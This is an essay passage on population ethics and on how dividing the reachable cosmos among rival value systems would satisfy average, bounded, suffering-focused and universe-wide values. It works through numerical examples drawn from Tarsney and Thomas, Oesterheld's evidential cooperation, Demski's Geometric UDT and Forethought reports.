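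A small example shows why. Suppose the Milky Way must choose between ten people at 8 and twenty people at 5. Without Andromeda, its inhabitants choose the ten, because they want the higher average. Now suppose Andromeda contains Z creatures with welfare 0. The averages become

80 / (10 + Z) and 100 / (20 + Z),

and the second is higher whenever Z is greater than 30. Thirty-one dull little animals in another galaxy are enough to change the decision. The same trick doesn't work in reverse, because nothing that happens in the Milky Way affects how total utilitarians rank the options in Andromeda. It might also fail if a much larger population already existed elsewhere, since the Andromedans could then hardly change the average.

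The Andromedans have changed what is best by the Milky Way's own standard without crossing a border, making a threat or telling a lie. Refusing to read their messages wouldn't protect the people of the Milky Way, because they would then make the wrong choice by that standard without knowing it. If they did read the messages, they would have to check the evidence, since the Andromedans could forge it instead of breeding animals.

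The people of the Milky Way could decide to average only over their own galaxy. They would then have an own-domain value, and Andromeda would no longer matter to them. But they would also have given up wanting the universe to be better, which some would be reluctant to do just to simplify their decisions.

A less drastic option is to count only people whom one's choices can still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas show that this can bring people with the same value into conflict. Suppose Ada and Ben are both average utilitarians who ignore the past. Ada must choose between creating one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, and creating one person with welfare −1, who will live later. Ben will then choose between creating three people with welfare 5 and creating one person with welfare 6.

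If Ada creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and create the one at 6, which leaves Ada with an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that person in his average and does better by creating three people at 5. The average is then 3.5, so Ada creates the worse life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 by Ada's count and 5 by Ben's.

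## Can it matter what happens in regions no one can reach?

Ada and Ben worked against each other because each ignored people they could no longer affect. Someone who counts everyone avoids this problem, but may have to count an enormous number of strangers. The expansion of space is accelerating, and more distant galaxies recede from us faster, so a signal sent today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Tarsney and Thomas cite estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach in principle, that light from about 400 billion has had time to reach us, and that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe. We could therefore reach less than 1% of the universe, and nobody knows an upper limit on its size.

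No division can assign the other 99% to anyone. But what happens there may still change how much a party's own share is worth to her, and she may also care about those events for their own sake.

### When humanity's part is small

Territory is easier to divide among people who would be satisfied with a limited amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia in our solar system with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is far better, a conclusion that strikes many people as fanatical. One way to avoid it is to put a limit on how good a world can be. Someone whose values have such a limit might get most of what she wants from a modest share of the territory.

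Whether she does depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose she scores the universe as

V = N / (N + 100),

where N is the number of flourishing galaxies anywhere. The score climbs towards 1 but never gets there. Suppose also that humanity can fill 200 galaxies. The table shows how much of humanity's possible contribution comes from the first 100.

| Flourishing galaxies out of reach | Share of the possible gain from humanity's first 100 |
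|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% |

If value were linear, the share would be exactly 50%. In an otherwise empty universe, she would be fairly content with half of the available galaxies. With 10,000 flourishing galaxies elsewhere, the second hundred is worth almost as much as the first. Her formula hasn't changed, but humanity is now adding to a much later part of the curve, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If Z is what exists elsewhere and x is what humanity adds, then

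V(Z + x) − V(Z) ≈ V′(Z) × x,

where V′(Z) is the slope of the curve at Z. The slope is tiny, so humanity makes very little difference to the universe as a whole. But it is nearly the same for every galaxy humanity might add, so she will choose between options here almost as though her value were linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a limit on the value of the whole universe makes hardly any practical difference.

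The argument works only if her score keeps rising as the number of flourishing galaxies grows. If it stopped rising at 100 and there were 10,000 elsewhere, she would have nothing to gain here. All-or-nothing values have the same problem. If life is common, someone who wants a universe without any suffering probably can't have it, and by her values nothing would improve even if everyone within reach gave up cruelty. The argument also assumes that there is a great deal of value elsewhere, but Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of other civilisations entirely speculative.

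A limit of this kind makes her choices depend strangely on astronomy. Suppose she can have 100 galaxies for certain or a 60% chance of 200. By her formula, she should take the certain 100 if the rest of the universe is empty, but gamble if it contains 10,000 flourishing galaxies, even though neither option affects those galaxies. This is the same problem as with the ancient Egyptians. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), uses this sort of dependence against people who refuse to chase tiny probabilities of enormous value. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind such arguments, including separability, are themselves inconsistent with fanaticism. So the strange dependence counts against bounded value, but it doesn't show that we should be fanatics.

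### Limiting only the difference we make

She could instead apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, only what we do inside our bubble matters, however many others there are, so distant galaxies can't make the curve closer to a straight line.

One problem is that the view can favour an option that is plainly worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Option A adds 5 either way, so the total is equally likely to be 5 or 15. Option B adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the total is equally likely to be 16 or 6, which is better. But suppose we count the difference we make at face value up to a maximum of 5. Then option A scores 5 and option B scores 0.5, the average of 5 and −4, so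 the view favours A. This violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that a prospect is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

She also has to decide whether to subtract bad things from good ones before or after applying the limit. Suppose humanity can produce either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and no bad, and that the limit converts an amount g into a score of g/(g + 1). If she subtracts before applying the limit, the options leave 9 and 5 units, which score 0.90 and 0.83, so she prefers the first option. If she applies the limit to good and bad separately and then subtracts, the first option scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second still scores 0.83, so she prefers the second.

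Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with putting a limit on value, whether the limit applies to goods minus bads or to each separately. Suppose a utopia around one star reaches half the limit. If bads are subtracted first, a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of horrors cancel out, and adding one such utopia raises the total from zero to half the limit. It seems absurd that so small a change could matter so much. If the limit applies separately, and treats good and bad alike, one star system's worth of horrors cancels half the value of a civilisation that has filled every reachable galaxy with good things.

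If the future is divided, one cruel owner of a single star system could therefore ruin it for her. A limit on the difference humanity makes lets her stop caring about aliens, but her human neighbours still count, and under the second method their cruelty matters to her even more. She would be content with her own territory only if she applied the limit to that territory alone and ignored everything else, which would make hers an own-domain value.

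### Averages in a large universe

Distant populations also straighten out values that aren't additive. Suppose a background population of Z people has average welfare z, and we add n people with welfare w. The overall average changes by

n(w − z) / (Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, this is roughly n(w − z)/Z, so adding twice as many people makes twice the difference. An average utilitarian will then rank her options much like a critical-level utilitarian whose critical level is the background average z. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a range of theories, including several egalitarian views that come to agree with prioritarianism.

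The background population is large even without aliens. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and one in ten died each year. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, still gives a total of about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

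They then ask how much present people should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 10¹⁰ people alive now have welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with welfare 2 will exist only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The catastrophe has a probability of one half, and the background population has an average welfare of 0. We can then calculate how much each person alive now should give up to lower that probability by one in a billion, if we want the highest expected average welfare.

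| Background population | Welfare each present person should give up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

On the critical-level view, present people should accept a 2% loss of welfare for a very small reduction in risk, whatever the background. The average view has the same implication when the background is largest.

This could simplify decisions for an average utilitarian who owns a galaxy. If the background is much larger than the population of all the galaxies in the division, she no longer has to keep track of what the other owners do. But the background population's average welfare is now her critical level, so she needs to know what it is, and no one can find out. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero, and perhaps negative, if most of the background consists of small animals. If the background consists mostly of advanced civilisations,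 the average could be almost anything.

She might count only the people who live where her actions can still have effects. That restriction set Ada and Ben against each other, and Tarsney and Thomas have two further objections to it. First, it is hard to see why an action should gain any credit for improving the part of the universe one can affect if it makes the universe as a whole worse. Second, the restriction may not remove the background, because on a conservative estimate 10¹² wild mammals will live in the next century, and most of our choices will barely change how many of them have good or bad lives.

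### Cooperating with strangers who will never hear of it

Someone who wants as little suffering as possible cares directly about what happens in unreachable galaxies, though she seems unable to help there. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that she can still cooperate with people who live in those galaxies. This idea is now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

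Oesterheld adapts a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without consulting one another. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person cares only about her own money. She gets $5 more by defecting whatever the others do, but each person gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. The letter also tells them that Hofstadter chose the twenty because they think alike about strange problems, so each person's decision is evidence about what the others will do. If cooperating raises her probability that each of the others cooperates by q, she should expect $38q more from them, which exceeds the $5 she gives up whenever q is above about 13%.

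The same reasoning applies to the two civilisations that hate each other's customs. Suppose neither can ever reach or observe the other, but each knows that the other exists and reasons in much the same way. Each loses 1 by giving up its own custom and 3 if the other keeps its custom. If one civilisation's abstaining is evidence that raises the probability of the other's abstaining by more than a third, abstaining has the higher expected score, even without a treaty or inspectors.

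In Oesterheld's example, a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it by one more unit, or create something worth 100 units to people elsewhere who value art and discovery. An art lover elsewhere has plenty of interesting things around her and could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. If they reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause. The woman doesn't need to help someone who could help her in return, because her generosity is evidence of how everyone who reasons as she does will act, including people she can't benefit.

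All this requires people to care about what happens across the universe. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a gifted species in a part of the multiverse with different physical laws, who care only about Namuhs. We can't create any Namuhs here, and they don't care about simulated ones, so nothing we do could be good or bad by their values. The same is true of anyone with a value of the form u(x₁) if nobody elsewhere can alter x₁. Such people have nothing to gain from this kind of cooperation, although they are the easiest to satisfy with a division of territory. The people with the most to gain are those with universe-wide values, which are the hardest to satisfy with territory.

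Many people have both kinds of value. Oesterheld expects that many supporters of legal cannabis would still be uncomfortable if their own daughter started smoking it regularly. Distant strangers can ignore this discomfort, which concerns only people close to the supporters, and consider what the supporters want for societies in general. Finnveden likewise addresses his advice partly to people who have some universe-wide values alongside others.

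Finnveden draws a lesson for people who compete for influence on the same planet. Suppose faction A can spend its money on beating faction B or on preventing a disaster that both fear. Far away, there are probably supporters of B who face the same choice in a contest with supporters of A. If the local supporters of A choose to prevent the disaster, that is evidence that the distant supporters of B will too, so A can expect to gain some influence there to make up for what it loses here. A party that reasons this way when dividing the future will fight less hard for extra galaxies, provided its rivals also have universe-wide values.

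### Why the cooperation might fail

The argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Causal decision theorists evaluate an action only by what it causes, and nothing we do causes anything in an unreachable galaxy. They would defect in Hofstadter's game, even against people who think exactly as they do, and would regret only that the others defected too. Anyone who agrees with them has no reason to cooperate with distant strangers.

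People who accept evidence of this kind still need to ask whom it is about. If I sacrifice some of my own cause to help yours, that may be evidence that people who share my values will do the same, to the detriment of my cause. Suppose there are equally many distant people with my values and with yours, and each sacrifice sets one cause back by 1 unit and advances the other by 3. Cooperation then benefits my cause only if my choice is more than a third as much evidence about people with your values as about people with mine. Finnveden notes that the case for cooperating is much the same whatever one values, which suggests that this ratio is close to one. But he also notes that a person's decision may be better evidence about those who resemble her closely, and sharing her values may be part of the resemblance. He guesses that the ratio is at least a tenth. At exactly a tenth, we should help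 only when the other cause gains more than ten times what ours loses.

Even willing partners may gain nothing by cooperating. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule separate universes, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every paperclip the king makes for the queen uses steel he could have turned into staples, so a trade would leave neither better off. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because resources usually suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

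Cooperators must also guess what strangers want. Oesterheld thinks rough guesses are enough, since we only need to benefit many distant cooperators, not any particular species. Finnveden suggests that reducing suffering may be a good target, because a dislike of suffering may be widespread while a vision of the ideal future may be peculiar to one species. If ten times as many distant people share our view of suffering as share our view of a good future, but our choices are half as much evidence about what they do, then cooperation makes reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to promoting our ideal. These numbers are only an illustration, because we have no data on what aliens value.

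Finally, cooperators have to settle on the same compromise without talking to one another. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties don't know one another's values or circumstances. He shows that they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Without shared weights, I might give up two units of my cause to produce one of yours while you give up two of yours to produce one of mine, leaving each cause a unit worse off. Shared weights prevent this because at most one of those trades can increase the weighted sum.

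Treutlein suggests the *Nash bargaining solution* as a possible focal point, an outcome that each party might choose because it expects the others to choose it too. This solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without an agreement. But the parties may disagree about what would have happened without one, and they can't communicate to resolve the disagreement.

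### Neighbours in other possible worlds

A region can be out of reach because it doesn't exist. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* concerns values that extend to worlds that might have existed. In its example, people are about to build a machine that will act on human values, and they have narrowed those values down to two equally likely hypotheses, that humans value puppies or that they value rainbows. The machine will find out which is true within three seconds of starting up, and can then fill the universe with either. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, while a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

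The machine follows *updateless decision theory*, so before seeing any evidence it picks the policy with the highest expected value, and then it sticks to that policy. The expected values depend on whether each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true.

| Policy | Each value concerns its own world | Each value concerns both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
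| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to learn what humans value and provide it. This works like a division that gives each hypothesis one possible world as its domain. In the last column, a lover of rainbows also wants rainbows in the world where humans love puppies. The policy "always make rainbows" then has a 50% chance of being worth 200, for an expected value of 100, which beats learning. If humans love puppies, the machine will discover this almost at once and still make only rainbows.

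Demski calls hypotheses like those in the last column "nosy neighbors". A value can concern a world that doesn't exist, because the actual world can contain facts about that world. For instance, someone may simulate in detail how things would have gone, or a mathematical structure may describe it. A person who cares about puppy-like patterns in an abstract mathematical system, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer, already has a value of this kind.

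In this example, values have to be very nosy to cause trouble. If the other world counts n times as much as one's own, always making rainbows has an expected value of 50 + 50n, which exceeds the 95 from learning only when n is above 0.9. But if puppies were worth only 10, learning would be worth 55, and always making rainbows would be better once n passed 0.1. So when one set of values is much easier to satisfy than another, a little nosiness is enough to cause trouble.

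The result also depends on how we compare the two scales. If we doubled every puppy score, the best policy in the last column would be to always make puppies, with an expected value of 180. Demski's remedy avoids this dependence by treating the choice of policy as a negotiation between representatives of the two hypotheses. If the representatives can't agree, the machine learns what humans value and provides it. Otherwise it follows the Nash bargaining solution, which stays the same when we double one side's scores.

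With the numbers in the table, the representatives have nothing to trade, because every gain in rainbow value reduces puppy value by the same proportion in both worlds. The machine therefore does what humans actually value. Trade becomes possible if the trade-off differs between the worlds. Suppose the puppy-lovers' world could produce either 90 units of puppy value or 200 of rainbow value, and the rainbow-lovers' world either 200 of puppy value or 100 of rainbow value. Without an agreement, the puppy-lovers get 90 and the rainbow-lovers get 100. If each world makes what the other's inhabitants love, both sides get 200, and the product of their gains is 110 × 100. Each side does better by its own standard, although the people in each world are surrounded by things they don't care about.

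*Geometric UDT* admits that the remedy fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose we add one hypothesis that humans want as many spirals as possible and another that they want as few as possible. A trade between puppies and rainbows that doesn't change the number of spirals gives the new pair no gain, so the product is 110 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as with no agreement. The rule then gives no reason to make the trade, though it would benefit two sides and harm none. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can benefit one side without harming another, and Demski suggests looking for a large coalition of hypotheses to satisfy instead. A reader also pointed out that if two sides both lose, their losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must exclude outcomes that are worse than no agreement.

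Another reader thought there was nothing to fix, because if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski replied that this is right if humans value both things, each with half their weight. But if they have one true value and don't yet know which it is, always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the machine could easily avoid. The reader answered that the distinction makes no difference if people want their true value satisfied even in worlds where they would have held the other one. Demski took this to mean that the case for learning what people value assumes that their values aren't nosy. He still defended his remedy, arguing that people can know it serves their true values better, whatever those turn out to be. But in this example that isn't true for a nosy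 lover of rainbows, who gets 200 if the machine always makes rainbows and only 100 if it learns what people value.

The reader's conclusion follows from the numbers, but few people's values seem to fit them. Someone who loves puppies might wish that everyone had puppies and still not want to impose them on a version of herself who loved rainbows. She would want each version to get what that version values, which is goodwill rather than nosiness. A commitment against suffering is different, because someone who thinks torture is terrible would probably say that it would still be terrible if she had grown up to enjoy it. Demski calls hypotheses that concern only their own world "nice neighbors", and a reader objected that such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

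## Which values lose when the cosmos is divided, and how much?

If the cosmos were divided among rival values, people who don't care what happens outside their own share could get almost everything they want. Their indifference may be callous, since it extends even to whether their neighbours are being tortured. People who do care about what happens elsewhere would lose something, and how much depends on the form of their values as well as on how strongly they hold them.

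### Why nearly everyone might be satisfied

The optimistic case for dividing the cosmos is that some people want far less of it than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. This would fit inside the solar system. If most people want something like it, the whole Milky Way would give them far more room than they need. Total utilitarians who got every other reachable galaxy would give up only about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had.

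How well each side does depends on which resources it gets as well as how many. In the model from *Stratified Utopia*, one side prefers nearby resources and the other distant ones, and each values its favourites a hundred times as much as the rest. If each side gets half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, both score 50.5. If they then swap so that each holds all of its favourites, both score 100.

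Differences other than location also make such swaps possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that one group might want star systems with habitable planets while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. One group might want its resources soon, while another is happy to wait. Some groups might also accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, while more cautious groups would refuse it.

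Rivals could also divide the future by time. Everyday values might govern the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards. *Stratified Utopia* rejects this because people who care about their families and holy places don't want either to disappear on a fixed date, however distant. Such people may be content with a small region, but they want to keep it indefinitely.

Some groups may not need separate territories. Forethought calls two values *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they can create beings with 90% of the greatest possible bliss and 90% of the greatest possible wisdom, sharing a galaxy gives each group 90% of what it wants, while splitting it gives each only 50%. Worshippers of rival gods can't share this way. Forethought suggests that either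 would gain more from a bargain with an environmentalist than from one with the other worshipper, even though the two worshippers' values look more alike.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives further reasons why a great expansion of resources might reduce conflict. People can get enough of some things, and many people can use the same information without leaving less for anyone else. A fight over the new resources could also destroy far more than the winner would gain from taking a disproportionate share.

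These are reasons to think a division could satisfy many people, but they don't show that one will happen. *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of the arrangement it describes at about 5%, by multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Everyday and exotic values have comparable influence at the time | 50% |
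| They still want different resources at the time | 45% |
| The allocation lasts | 30% |

The author calls this a naive multiplication and says the figure could easily change. The premise that the allocation lasts lowers the result most, and without it the product would be 17%. The author gives the first premise the highest probability, thinking that markets, negotiations and even wars would tend to give each side what it values most, since that is what it will pay or fight hardest for. A reader replied that a war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. That seems right if one side is much stronger, and the author accepts that no stratification would follow if a single value dominated. The 5% applies only to one arrangement, with everyday life near the Earth and exotic projects farther out, so other divisions could be more likely.

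MacAskill is hopeful about compromise but doesn't expect it to achieve most of what is possible. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he calls it the most likely route to a near-best future. He still guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only 5% to 10% of what it could be. (This is a guess about how good the future will be, so its resemblance to the 5% in *Stratified Utopia* is accidental.)

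### What a tenth of the cosmos is worth

Suppose a party receives a tenth of the reachable universe, or about 2 billion galaxies, and people who don't share its values receive the rest. We can compare its gain from this share with its gain from owning everything, measuring both from a starting point where the others own everything and produce none of what the party wants.

| What the party wants | Gain from a tenth, as a share of the gain from owning everything | Reason |
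|---|---|---|
| A good life for its own community | Nearly 100% | Its needs run out long before its galaxies do |
| At least one wilderness somewhere | 100% | One planet is enough |
| As much of some good as possible | 10%, plus whatever the others produce after all | Every galaxy adds the same amount |
| As little suffering as possible | 10%, if suffering would be spread evenly | The party can prevent suffering only in its own tenth |
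| No suffering anywhere | 0% | Some suffering remains elsewhere |
| Equality everywhere, or everyone worshipping the same god | 0%, and possibly worse than if nobody had settled space | The others live and worship differently |

The first row describes an own-domain value with a point of satiation. Suppose the community's score is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of galaxies it owns, so one galaxy gives it half the maximum score. With 2 billion galaxies instead of 20 billion, it loses less than one part in a billion of its score. *Stratified Utopia* raises the concern that expanding alien civilisations might leave humanity with too little for everyday values, and cites a model in which we end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. But even if humanity had only 100,000 galaxies, a tenth of them would give this community more than 99.9% of the score it could get from all of them.

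Someone who wants wilderness to exist is just as easy to satisfy. She may not need any territory of her own, because she gets what she wants if someone else keeps a wilderness.

Someone whose value is linear in resources gets a tenth of the possible gain from a tenth of the galaxies. She may also benefit from what the others do with their galaxies, if she cares about her favourite good wherever it exists. If they produce half as much of that good per galaxy as she does, she ends up with 10% + 45% = 55% of the maximum. If they produce a thousandth as much, she ends up with 10.09%.

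Which figure is more accurate depends on how much better the best use of a galaxy is than an ordinary one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the difference is very large. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. They admit that both men were probably exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

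Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is more cautious, and leaves open whether the best use of resources is more than a thousand times as good as most others. In informal polls, people generally refused a gamble with equal chances of death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. That suggests they don't think the best experiences are enormously better than ordinary ones, although they may have refused because they were afraid to die.

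Parties that share a moral theory may still produce little that the others value. Forethought notes that two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and about which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If each fills half the universe with what they consider the purest pleasure, each may think the other has wasted almost all of the other half.

In the table, someone who wants as much joy as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible both get 10%, because the table starts from a universe that other people already own. Suppose instead that space is unsettled and contains neither joy nor suffering. If settlement would bring 100 units of suffering, spread evenly, the suffering minimiser can prevent 10 of them by leaving her tenth empty. She is still 90 units worse off than if space had stayed empty, whereas the joy maximiser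 is 10 units better off if her tenth contains 10 units of joy. This is why, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, some suffering-focused and environmentalist views might regard any widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe. On such views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve.

Someone who wants no suffering anywhere gains nothing from owning a tenth of the cosmos, or even 99% of it, if the rest contains a single suffering creature. She has to hope that every other owner will prevent suffering voluntarily. If there are nine others and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all succeed is 39%. If there are 999 others and each has a 99% chance, it is about 1 in 23,000. So dividing the future among more owners can make things worse for her even if each is more careful.

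A demand for equality is just as hard to satisfy. Suppose everyone starts with welfare of 5. After the division, one group chooses natural lives worth 10 and another chooses enhanced lives worth 100. Everyone is better off, but there is now a gap of 90 between the two groups. Egalitarians with a separate territory can't close that gap by anything they do within it.

If a creed wants everyone to worship its god, a divided universe can be worse by its standards than an empty one. Suppose each of two creeds gains a point for every galaxy that honours its own god and loses a point for every galaxy that honours the other's. If one creed has 10 galaxies and the other has 90, the smaller creed scores −80, whereas an empty universe would have given it 0. An equal split gives both creeds 0, which is no better for either than leaving all 100 galaxies empty.

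Most people's values are mixtures of these. Suppose a woman who owned the whole universe would get 90 points from contentment with her own community's life and 10 from reducing suffering elsewhere. With a tenth of the universe, she would get nearly all of the 90 points and one of the 10, or about 91% of the total. If the weights were reversed, she would get about 19%. Without knowing the weights, we can infer very little from the size of her territory about how well a division would suit her.

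### How much harm can a few bad star systems do?

If someone's values have an upper limit, a tenth of the universe might bring her close to it, but *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that this works only if the other groups produce nothing she considers bad. How much bad she can tolerate depends on whether she subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit (joint aggregation) or afterwards (separate aggregation).

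With separate aggregation, one star system of horrors can cancel half the value of a universe otherwise full of utopias, if a single system of either kind is enough to get halfway to its limit. If s is the number of star systems of either kind, this fits the formula

s/(s + 1).

Forethought shows how small that amount of bad is. The reachable universe contains about 10²² stars, so if we compare it to global wealth of $400 trillion, the bad system corresponds to about four millionths of a cent. (Forethought's own comparison is with less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which appears to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

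On the same view, nine bad systems would bring the total down to 0.1. Someone who owned 90% of the universe and filled it with happy people would lose almost all of its value because of what happened in nine systems she didn't control.

Under joint aggregation, bad systems lower her score much less, up to a point. Suppose she fills her own tenth with utopias, and the other owners' star systems are either bad or neutral. As long as fewer than a ninth of those systems are bad, the goods outnumber the bads by so many that her score is close to 1. This is still true when 11% are bad, but at 12% the bads outnumber the goods and her score falls to almost −1.

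She could avoid both problems by moving the halfway point. Suppose she still uses separate aggregation and one in a million of the other owners' star systems is bad. The table shows her score for different halfway points, both when she fills her own tenth with utopias and when she fills the whole universe with them.

| Star systems needed to get halfway to either limit | Goods in her tenth | Bads elsewhere | Total with a tenth | Total if she owned everything |
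|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 0.09 | 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

If her halfway point is 10¹⁸ star systems, a tenth of the universe gives her 99% of what she could have, despite 9 million billion bad star systems elsewhere. So someone with values of this kind can do very well under a division. But she would also have to think that a flourishing civilisation around one star has only about a billionth of a billionth of the greatest possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a higher limit no longer fits the intuition that made limits attractive, which is that a common-sense utopia is already about as good as things get. If the halfway point is higher still, her value becomes nearly linear, and she again wants far more than a tenth.

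Forethought also argues that there is probably no limit on how bad the world can be. Making a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, while making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better. If goods have a limit and bads don't, even a universe of utopias can't make up for enough misery. Forethought points out that if the limit on goods is low, this view makes human survival bad in expectation when the chance of someone filling the reachable universe with misery is more than 1 in 10²². Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view.

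We don't know how many people combine goods and bads in any of these ways, and most have probably never thought about it. Even so, the calculations cast doubt on a conclusion of *Convergence and Compromise*, which is that if nobody can carry out threats to destroy value, compromise will produce a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones. People create bad things for many reasons besides extortion. An owner might fill a galaxy with wild animals because she loves nature, or with digital servants because she finds them useful. Someone who totals goods and bads separately could lose nearly everything to such neighbours without being threatened by any of them.

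### What if the majority bans what a minority values most?

If people with nosy preferences are in the majority, they may be able to avoid their losses by passing laws that apply in every territory, which shifts the losses to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because people think them unnatural or a threat to order. MacAskill compares this to most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best things money can buy.

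The comparison is imperfect, because many supporters of drug laws believe the drugs harm users and their families. A future ban might have a weaker justification. Suppose a minority of hedonists wants to fill its territory with "happiness machines", beings who live in constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. If the majority thinks those things make a life good, it may consider a galaxy of happiness machines a tragic waste and vote to forbid them everywhere.

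A ban on what a minority values most can hurt it as much as losing most of its galaxies. Suppose hedonists own a tenth of the universe, and a galaxy of happiness machines is worth 100 to them, while the best legal alternative is worth 1. If the majority bans happiness machines, the hedonists keep all their galaxies, but the value they get falls from 10% of the maximum to 0.1%. They would lose the same amount if the majority took 99% of their galaxies and let them use the rest as they liked.

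If the best legal alternative were worth 90, the hedonists would lose only a tenth of what they had. A ban is therefore most dangerous to people who think one use of resources is far better than any other. These people are also the least likely to benefit from what happens in other territories.

The majority may not care much about what it bans. Forethought notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to their group, and they lose nothing from a ban on something they never wanted. Under simple majority rule, 51% of voters can ban something they mildly dislike, even if it is what the other 49% value most.

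People with universe-wide values could gain more or lose more from a division if it allows common laws. Someone who wants no suffering anywhere gains nothing from a tenth of the universe, but she could get everything she wants from a law against cruelty that everyone obeys. If she loses the vote, though, the majority might require her to open her own territory to wild animals or other creatures that suffer. Whether such people should want common laws depends partly on how likely they are to be outvoted.

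A ban on torture protects creatures who never agreed to be tortured, while a ban on happiness machines may only spare the feelings of people who live elsewhere. But the majority could reply that the machines are victims too, because their makers designed them to be content without the things that make life worthwhile. A rule that permits bans only to protect victims wouldn't settle this disagreement.

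### Will people care about distant stars?

Most people may not want things that depend on the size of the cosmos. *Stratified Utopia* reports that the part of its author that enjoys weekend parties wouldn't be happier to learn that the universe is ten times larger, or sad to learn that it is a tenth of the size. If most people feel the same way, the bottom rows of the table for a tenth of the cosmos describe a few unusual moralists, and a division would suit nearly everyone else.

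The author doesn't fully trust this test, because people think more abstractly about distant things and might react differently to a real decision about distant galaxies. Experiments have found that distance softens people's condemnation of cruelty or theft only a little, though none has tested distances beyond Earth.

People who can already buy everything they want for themselves may spend the rest of their wealth on concerns they used to neglect. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that most of the cosmos will probably go to whichever preferences are slowest to be satisfied, but doubts that these will be altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

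This suggests that enormous wealth doesn't automatically make people care about strangers, but it is weak evidence about people who own galaxies. Some billionaires may be keeping their money to control a company, or planning to give it away when they die, and much philanthropy goes to hospitals and universities close to home.

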